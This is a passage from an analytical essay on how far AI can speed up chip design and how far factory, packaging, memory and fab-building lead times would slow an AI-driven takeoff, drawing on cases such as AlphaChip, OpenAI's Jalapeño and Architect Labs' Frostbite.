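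Other researchers disputed this. Andrew Kahng, a chip design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, wrote a favorable commentary on the paper but later retracted it. In 2023, his group published tests in which older methods and a commercial tool often did better than Google's method. Google's researchers replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, which was the main point of the method, and had used far less computing power. *Nature* attached a warning to the original paper in 2023 and removed the warning a year later, after an investigation.

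Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPU chips, which is some evidence that its layouts are good. But outsiders can't compare them with the alternatives, because Google's chip designs are secret. Google reports that in Trillium (TPU v6e), AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks with wires about 6% shorter than in the engineers' versions. Shorter wires save some power and space, but not nearly enough to change the trend in price-performance.

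AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs, produced an even smaller gain. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Engineers checked the change and accepted it. The company acknowledged that the synthesis tools would have caught the same waste later, so the result mainly showed that a language model could safely edit a circuit that experts had already optimized.

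Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to use AI to design the chips that future AI runs on. Sequoia, an investor in the company, says in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* that AlphaChip shaped four generations of TPU. Ricursive raised $300 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $4 billion. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a language model that Ricursive trained for $32 million, a variant of which runs the company's chip design platform. The announcement doesn't include a finished chip, so there is no hardware yet to judge the platform by.

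### Jalapeño

The best evidence comes from Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) announced that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. OpenAI credited its own AI models, along with Broadcom's experience and close work between OpenAI's hardware and software teams.

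In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) put the time at about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The two figures differ mainly because they count from different starting points. Even 16 months is very fast, but nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without AI. OpenAI also had a lot of money and a strong team, and it first used GPT-4o, which was far weaker than the models of 2026.

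In November 2026, OpenAI described the AI's contribution in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. According to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng, the models redesigned one multiplier to take up 15% less space and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the AI's changes shrank the logic by about 13% in Jalapeño's vector units and about 10% in its matrix units. Shan and colleagues had reported 8% for the vector units in August. The figures may differ because OpenAI measured area differently.

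A matrix unit that is 10% smaller leaves room for at most 11% more of them. At Epoch AI's 49% a year, this is worth

ln(1.11) ÷ ln(1.49) ≈ 0.26 years

or about three months of ordinary progress. The real gain is smaller, because much of a chip is memory and wiring.

OpenAI also worked on parts of AMD's leading GPU, which AMD's engineers had already optimized heavily. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area in less than five months, and says such progress would normally take about a year. If so, AI more than doubled the speed of this work. AMD has included some of the changes in chip designs that it recently sent for manufacturing.

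How good is the finished Jalapeño? In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), it does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's lab, but they consider the comparison somewhat unfair because Jalapeño's real competitor is Nvidia's newer Rubin. Both use the same TSMC process, and their main dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) are about the same size:

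| | Jalapeño | Rubin, per die |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 4-bit numbers | 13.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Rated power | 700 watts | 900–1,150 watts |
| Peak FLOP/s per watt | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ |

At its peak, Jalapeño therefore does as much arithmetic per watt as Rubin, or up to about a quarter more. On real models, it generated more text per megawatt than Rubin. Shan and colleagues attribute this largely to a simpler memory system that wastes less time and energy moving data.

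Per dollar of total cost, the two chips generated almost the same amount of text. Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. This typically cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. Jalapeño didn't use it yet, so with it Jalapeño could generate much more text per dollar than Rubin. But Jalapeño was tested on short, simple requests, and it might perform less well on long agent tasks.

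Jalapeño is also not designed for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), and most of the planned output won't arrive until late 2027.

AI may have made a larger difference to the programs that run on the chip. OpenAI reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Improvements like this reach users without a new chip design, and they could also speed up programs on existing GPUs.

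### Redwood and Frostbite

The startup Architect Labs hands much more of the design process to AI. In August 2026, it announced Redwood, an AI chip for robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system then wrote all the RTL, tests and supporting software in under two weeks. The company says the system can redo and recheck nearly everything within 48 hours of a change to the specification.

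Redwood currently runs language models on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture. FPGAs are useful for testing a design but much slower than a dedicated chip. Architect Labs projects that Redwood on Samsung's 8-nanometre process would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small robotics computer whose chip is made on a similar process. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, stresses that only the Jetson's figure in this comparison was measured.

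In November the company let its agents choose the architecture as well. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a general-purpose processor built around interaction nets, an idea from 1990. The processor represents a program as a web of connected nodes and runs it by rewriting pairs of them. The rewrites can't interfere with each other, so the processor can do many at once without first working out which steps depend on which. On a small chess puzzle, about twelve rewrites were ready to run at any time.

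People chose 25 test programs, and the agents could use ten of them to tune the design. In simulation, Frostbite's performance per watt compared with a conventional core was:

| Programs | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 10 that the agents tuned for | 6.02-fold |
| 15 that they hadn't seen | 3.83-fold |
| All 25 | 4.59-fold |

The unseen programs are the fairer test. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) adds that Frostbite was compared with a simple core, the kind that handles light background tasks in phones. No factory has made Frostbite, and it can't run existing software. The agents' first specification was 141 pages long and contained so many physically impossible numbers that the team deleted it.

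Even if the advantage holds up in a manufactured chip, it may not carry over to AI chips. Frostbite gets its advantage by finding independent work that a conventional processor can't easily detect. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of independent work, and GPUs already exploit this.

### How much can design gain without a better factory process?

In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained how the peak speed of the company's GPUs on AI arithmetic had risen about a thousandfold in ten years. The last column gives each source's share of the increase on a log scale.

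| Source of improvement | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16-fold | 40% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5-fold | 37% |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5-fold | 13% |
| Skipping zeros in the model | 2-fold | 10% |

Most of the gain came from changes to the design, which suggests that a good designer can do a lot with an old factory. But the breakdown understates the factories' contribution, because the designers needed more transistors to add arithmetic units. The GPU at the end of the period had about eleven times as many transistors as the one at the beginning. Memory bandwidth, which the breakdown leaves out, rose only about 13-fold.

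The design gains will also be hard to repeat. Number formats went from 32 bits to 8 over those ten years and have since reached 4. Halving the length again might double the speed, but models lose accuracy when the numbers get too short.

The gains from reducing instruction overhead have a similar limit. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction used about 30 picojoules of energy, while a simple multiplication and addition used 1.5, so about 95% of the energy went to overhead. Nvidia introduced instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, which use about 110 picojoules on arithmetic for the same overhead, reducing overhead to about 21% of the total. A perfect designer who removed all of the remaining overhead would make this part of the chip only 1.27 times as efficient.

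Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff made a general version of this argument in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), which used data on thousands of chips to separate gains from specialization and gains from better transistors. Engineers get a large improvement when they first build a dedicated chip for a task, but most of the progress after that comes from better transistors. Bitcoin-mining chips, for example, improved enormously, but after miners switched to dedicated chips, nearly all of the further improvement came from better transistors. If transistors stop improving, designers will eventually run out of ways to improve chips by rearranging them.

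One reply is that there may be better ways to do the calculation itself. The startup Tensordyne stores numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition and needs simpler circuits, but makes adding two numbers harder. It says its newly taped-out chip generates up to 17 times as many tokens per watt as systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell, according to Converge Digest, though that is the company's best case. A limit on improving today's designs needn't apply to a very different one, and AI agents can explore many more unusual designs than human teams have time for.

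Faster design could also make it worth specializing chips further. A chip that takes two years to design has to suit models that don't exist yet, so engineers keep it flexible, which uses extra space and power. If the design took two weeks, they could fit it closely to a current model. But manufacturing would still take time, and the model might be out of date by the time the chip was available in large numbers.

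### Cutting out the profit

Buyers could get much better price-performance without better chip designs, because a large part of what they pay is profit. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 and 2.5 times that of Nvidia's much newer GB300, partly because Google pays close to cost.

Nvidia's gross margin has been around 75%, so its products sell for about four times what they cost to produce. If that margin applies to the H100, selling it at cost would cut the TPU's advantage from 5.9-fold to about 1.5-fold. Most of the TPU's lead would then come from how Google buys it. That fourfold price cut would equal about three and a half years of progress at 49% a year.

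AI could help cause such a cut by making it cheaper for large buyers to design their own chips. Jalapeño already replaces Nvidia's margin with Broadcom's, which Shan and colleagues describe as lower but still high. They point out that Meta and Microsoft spent longer on their own AI chips without getting as far, so avoiding Nvidia's margin isn't enough if the chip is mediocre. While chips are scarce, whoever controls the scarcest input can charge more for it. If every AI company had an excellent design, they would all bid for the same TSMC production and high-bandwidth memory, and much of Nvidia's profit might move to those suppliers.

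### A one-off jump or a steeper trend?

A lower margin or a shorter design process improves price-performance only once. Suppose AI cuts design time from two years to one. Chip companies already work on several generations at the same time, so they can release a new one every year or so even if each takes much longer to design. Halving the design time would make each chip a year less out of date when it is released. Price-performance would rise by 49% and then keep growing at its old rate.

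The trend becomes steeper only if each year brings more improvement than it would have under the old trend. The table compares a twofold jump in price-performance today with a halving of its doubling time, which means growth of about 122% a year.

| Years from now | Old trend | Old trend after a twofold jump | Growth twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
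| 5 | 7.3 | 15 | 54 |
| 10 | 54 | 108 | 2,900 |

The jump matters more for the first 21 months, which could cover an entire takeoff. After that, the steeper trend quickly becomes far more important.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes how the trend could steepen. It distinguishes three feedback loops. One is the software intelligence explosion. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI researchers, who design even better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The software loop can run fastest because it needs no new hardware. The chip-technology loop has to wait for factories to make each new design, and the chip-production loop has to wait for new factories to be built.

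They argue that each loop could drive accelerating progress by itself, and that the chip loops could continue after software reached its limits. Together, the three loops might increase effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. This estimate is very speculative, and the exact number hardly matters at that scale, but it illustrates how far today's chips are from the best that physics allows.

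In Davidson's 2023 model, FLOP per dollar doubles five times for each doubling of cumulative hardware research, which gives a rough idea of how strong the chip-technology loop could be. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, each doubling of FLOP per dollar would take only 57% as long as the last. Even if better designs accounted for just a third of the five doublings and better factories for the rest, design alone would give 1.7 doublings, and progress would still accelerate, with each doubling taking about 76% as long as the one before.

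But such a loop can accelerate and then stop almost at once if there is little left to improve. For arithmetic on chips like today's, removing the overhead and halving the size of the number format again would together give about a 2.5-fold gain, or little more than one doubling. Better memory systems could add a several-fold gain for some kinds of work, and an entirely new kind of chip might add more. Suppose all these gains, combined with lower profit margins, came to tenfold. That would equal nearly six years of ordinary progress in price-performance, which falls short of a ten-year discontinuity. It would also equal about one year of growth in effective compute at the pace of the early 2020s.

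To keep the loop going, AI would also have to improve the manufacturing process: smaller or stacked transistors, new materials, better memory and better manufacturing equipment. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill include this research in their chip-technology loop. Manufacturing probably has far more room for improvement than circuit design, but an AI can't check a new material or etching method as quickly as it can check RTL, because somebody has to process real wafers, measure them and try again.

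## How quickly can chip factories respond?

A new chip design doesn't help AI research until factories have made the chips and someone has installed them. This takes most of a year even if factories have spare capacity. If they don't, it can take several years, because someone has to build more factories first.

### From tape-out to a working data center

After tape-out, a chip factory, or fab, prints the design onto silicon wafers layer by layer. Meanwhile, memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory stacks close together and wires them up. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, calls its version of this step CoWoS. Server makers then build the tested chips into racks, which need a data center with enough power and cooling to run them.

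Epoch AI estimates that today's AI chips use wafer capacity about 16 weeks before they ship, and packaging capacity and memory about 8 weeks before. Those figures are for chips already in production. A new design normally goes through the factory twice, once for a small test batch and once in volume. The table shows the earliest date chips could be in use if their design tapes out on day one. Its times for testing and installation are assumptions.

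| Step | Time | Weeks since tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Making and packaging the test batch | 16 weeks | 16 |
| Testing it (assumed) | 8 weeks | 24 |
| Making and packaging the first large batch | 16 weeks | 40 |
| Installing it where power is ready (assumed) | 4 weeks | 44 |

On this schedule, the chips start helping researchers after about ten months. If the test batch has a serious fault, a corrected one adds another 24 weeks. A company that trusted its design completely could skip the test batch and order full production on day one, which would cut the total to 20 weeks. Very reliable AI verification might make that risk reasonable. But 20 weeks may be an underestimate, since Epoch AI's 16 weeks may not include all of a wafer's time in the fab.

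Producing chips in large numbers takes longer. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's head of packaging, Jun He, said the company has to take packaging of a new product from zero to peak output in three quarters, 30% faster than before. At that pace, shipments would peak about a year and a half after tape-out. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is slower, with most of its planned output coming about two years after tape-out.

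Chips that AI designs during a one-year takeoff would therefore mostly arrive too late to affect it. In a longer takeoff, they could make a large difference soon after arriving, because factories now produce so many chips relative to the existing stock. If the world's AI computing power triples every year, as it did in 2025, a month's production adds about 9% to the total. If every production line had switched to a chip ten times as good, a month's production would add about 92%, and the total would double in about five weeks. With a chip 2.5 times as good, doubling would take between four and five months. The changeover would spread out the first gains, but factories would mainly delay the jump in computing power rather than make it gradual.

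### How long expansion takes

A developer that wants more than the factories already produce has to wait longer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from deciding on a project to having it in use, for different sizes of investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
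| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Building a fab takes roughly 1,700 times as much investment as buying GPUs, and about four years longer. On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds a little over a year to the wait. Epoch AI rounds this to one year but says the true figure might be as low as four months.

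Epoch AI forecast that longer lead times would slow growth, because it expected investors to wait for the returns on one project before paying for the next. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and continued growth of 2.2-fold a year would have produced a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected a cluster of that size around 2035.

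The estimated lead time for a new fab still looks accurate. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*).

The slowdown that Epoch AI expected to have started by now hasn't shown up yet, and growth has risen instead. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, well above the roughly $29 billion that 2.2-fold growth would have implied. Some of the extra money went on higher prices, and a year and a half is too short to test a forecast for 2035.

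One likely reason is that companies didn't wait for each project to finish before starting the next. A lead time delays deliveries without limiting how fast they grow. If a company triples its orders every year and each order takes four years, its deliveries also triple every year, with a four-year delay. Long lead times therefore do little to slow planned growth. They matter much more for a sudden, unforeseen need, because the only chips available will be those somebody ordered years earlier.

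### The machines that make the chips

Fabs print the finest patterns on advanced chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes commercially. Epoch AI estimated that ASML's equipment takes 12 to 18 months to deliver, and that a fab upgrade takes about two years, including installation and the time needed to reach good yields.

In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 of its standard EUV machines that year. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would mean about 85 machines and then about 110. Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* reports that customers had already booked nearly all the EUV machines ASML could make through 2027. By October, ASML expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers were asking about machines for 2029 and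 2030, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. A buyer without a booking could therefore wait well over 18 months.

ASML's suppliers and customers also have good reasons not to expand as fast as AI companies would like. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim explains that TSMC could go bankrupt if it built factories that customers didn't fully use. Makers of gas turbines, which many data centers need for power, are just as wary of expanding after a decade of flat sales.

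In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he believed that every customer was being honest about how many chips it wanted, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If several companies each plan to win the same market, their forecasts add up to more than the market. TSMC checks how far along its customers' data centers are, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

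TSMC did raise its capital budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. This is only about 15% more, in a year when demand far exceeded supply, and most of it pays for later production. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October call, says TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way. Its expansion of 3-nanometre production, which serves AI chips among others, looks like this:

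| Fab | Volume production, as planned in April 2026 | As planned in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | – |
| Second Arizona fab | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 | – |
| Additional fab in Tainan | Not yet announced | First half of 2028 |

Builders had already finished the Arizona fab by April, and TSMC was trying to speed everything up. Six months of effort brought the start of production forward by a few months at most. The additional Tainan fab looks much faster, at 15 to 20 months from announcement to production. But companies often start work before they announce it, and a fab is still far from full output when it starts volume production.

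Elon Musk's Terafab, a planned chip factory in Texas, is a test of whether a rich newcomer can move faster. ASML has taken Terafab's needs into account, but when analysts asked about the factory in April, TSMC's Wei said there are "no shortcuts". By October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity itself if it ran the factory.

Better manufacturing processes take the longest. Wei said that TSMC needs five to seven years to develop its next major process, A14, build the capacity and reach high output. Compared with the process before it, A14 makes chips 10% to 15% faster at the same power and fits nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt ASML's newest type of EUV machine until 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. If the easy gains from AI chip design run out and further progress depends on new processes,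 it will face similar delays.

### Packaging and memory

Packaging and memory can also limit chip production. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Each chip needs all three. Taking every advanced wafer from the makers of phones and laptops would have given the four companies about eight times as many wafers, but taking all the remaining packaging or memory would have given them at most 11% more of either.

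Packaging can expand faster than fabs can. According to figures Epoch AI collected, TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase in two years. Demand grew even faster, and in July 2026 Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed competition from Intel's packaging technology, since TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and could sell more if somebody else packaged the chips.

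Memory production is slower to expand because it needs its own fabs. The market for high-bandwidth memory grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but Heim says memory makers now lack clean-room space, the dust-free factory floor where chips are made. Few companies can build clean rooms, and those that can are fully booked. The shortage is also raising the prices of phones and laptops.

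Relieving one shortage soon exposes another. On TSMC's April call, an analyst said customers considered wafers the biggest constraint. Three months later, Wei was complaining about packaging. In October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026).

### What could make it faster?

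Colossus, a data center for more than 100,000 H100s, is often cited as a counterexample to long lead times. xAI built it in 122 days, three to six times as fast as the one to two years that Epoch AI gives as the usual figure. Meta, by contrast, expected its larger Hyperion site to take four or five years. Colossus shows that normal construction times are partly a matter of choice, since a determined company can build much faster. But the chips for Colossus had already been made, and if chips are scarce, finishing a data center sooner only means a longer wait for them.

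AI could also get more out of existing factories, for example by raising yields, the share of chips that work. This can multiply output by at most 1 ÷ yield, so raising a 60% yield to 100% would increase output by two thirds. TrendForce (2026) reports that yields for CoWoS packaging consistently exceed 98%, so perfecting it would add at most about 2%. Newer manufacturing processes typically have lower yields and so have more room to improve.

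The one to two years it takes a new fab to reach full output is a better target. Engineers spend much of this time working out what is going wrong, changing a setting and waiting for the next wafers. If they need six rounds of two months each, learning twice as much from each round would cut the total from twelve months to six. Thinking a thousand times as fast would barely help further, because the wafers would still take two months.

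Factories can also speed up or convert their machines. TSMC is adapting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and getting more wafers out of its existing tools. ASML sold €3.29 billion of servicing and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026. AI might find many more such improvements, which don't require new buildings. But a faster EUV machine raises output only if the rest of the factory can process the extra wafers.

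Old chips can also run new software immediately, without any new production, but there aren't many of them compared with what companies have bought recently. If the world's AI computing power triples every year, chips more than two years old provide only about a ninth of it.

Robots could speed up the physical work. Forethought's chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more chip factories, is part of a broader idea, the industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

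This would be extremely fast for a whole economy, but it isn't unusual for AI chips. Spending on them grew about fivefold between 2023 and 2025, slightly more than doubling each year. An industrial explosion at Binder's pace would therefore let the current boom continue long after it would otherwise have used up the world's spare money and factories, but it wouldn't cause a sudden jump in the supply of chips.

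AI that suddenly became able to run a construction site would at first have few robots to do the work. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production has doubled about every three years on average and can't rise far above that trend until new factories open. The supply of precision gears for robot joints limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Until more robots were built, people following the AI's instructions could do much of the work.

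Better thinking can shorten some parts of each stage much more than others:

| Stage | What better thinking could save | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Making a new chip | Faulty test batches | Processing, packaging and delivery |
| Bringing a fab to full output | Rounds of trial and error | Each round's wafers |
| Building a fab | Poor planning and scheduling | Construction, and making and installing the machines |
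| Building a data center | Design work and idle crews | Construction, turbines and grid connections |

Permits can delay a new chip factory, and more skilled engineers can't remove that delay, though a government can waive the permits in a day. Epoch AI notes that US federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, although it expects them to cause much less delay now.

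If robots halved the construction time of a fab and AI halved the time to reach full output, a new fab would take about one and a half to two and a half years by Wei's figures, instead of three to five. The time saved would matter a lot in a takeoff lasting a decade but very little in one lasting a year.

### Which routes to a takeoff have to wait?

How much factories slow a takeoff depends on what it needs from them:

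| Route | What it needs from factories | Earliest large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI software | Nothing | At once |
| Running a new model on chips already in use | Nothing | At once |
| Moving existing chips into one training run | Nothing, if the links between them are fast enough | Days to weeks |
| Outbidding others for new chips | A larger share of current output | About half a year |
| AI-designed chips | Production on existing lines | About 10 months to 2 years |
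| Upgrading fabs | New machines | About 2 years |
| New fabs | Buildings, machines and trained staff | 3 to 5 years |

Factories still affect the software route indirectly, because AI researchers who run short of compute for experiments can't get more any faster than the lower rows of the table show.

The full waiting times also apply only if nobody starts preparing before the takeoff begins. But TSMC's new fabs are due to open in 2027 and 2028 regardless of what happens in AI before then. If a takeoff began in 2028, factories that companies decided to build two or three years earlier would be supplying chips, and their production lines could also make AI-designed chips.
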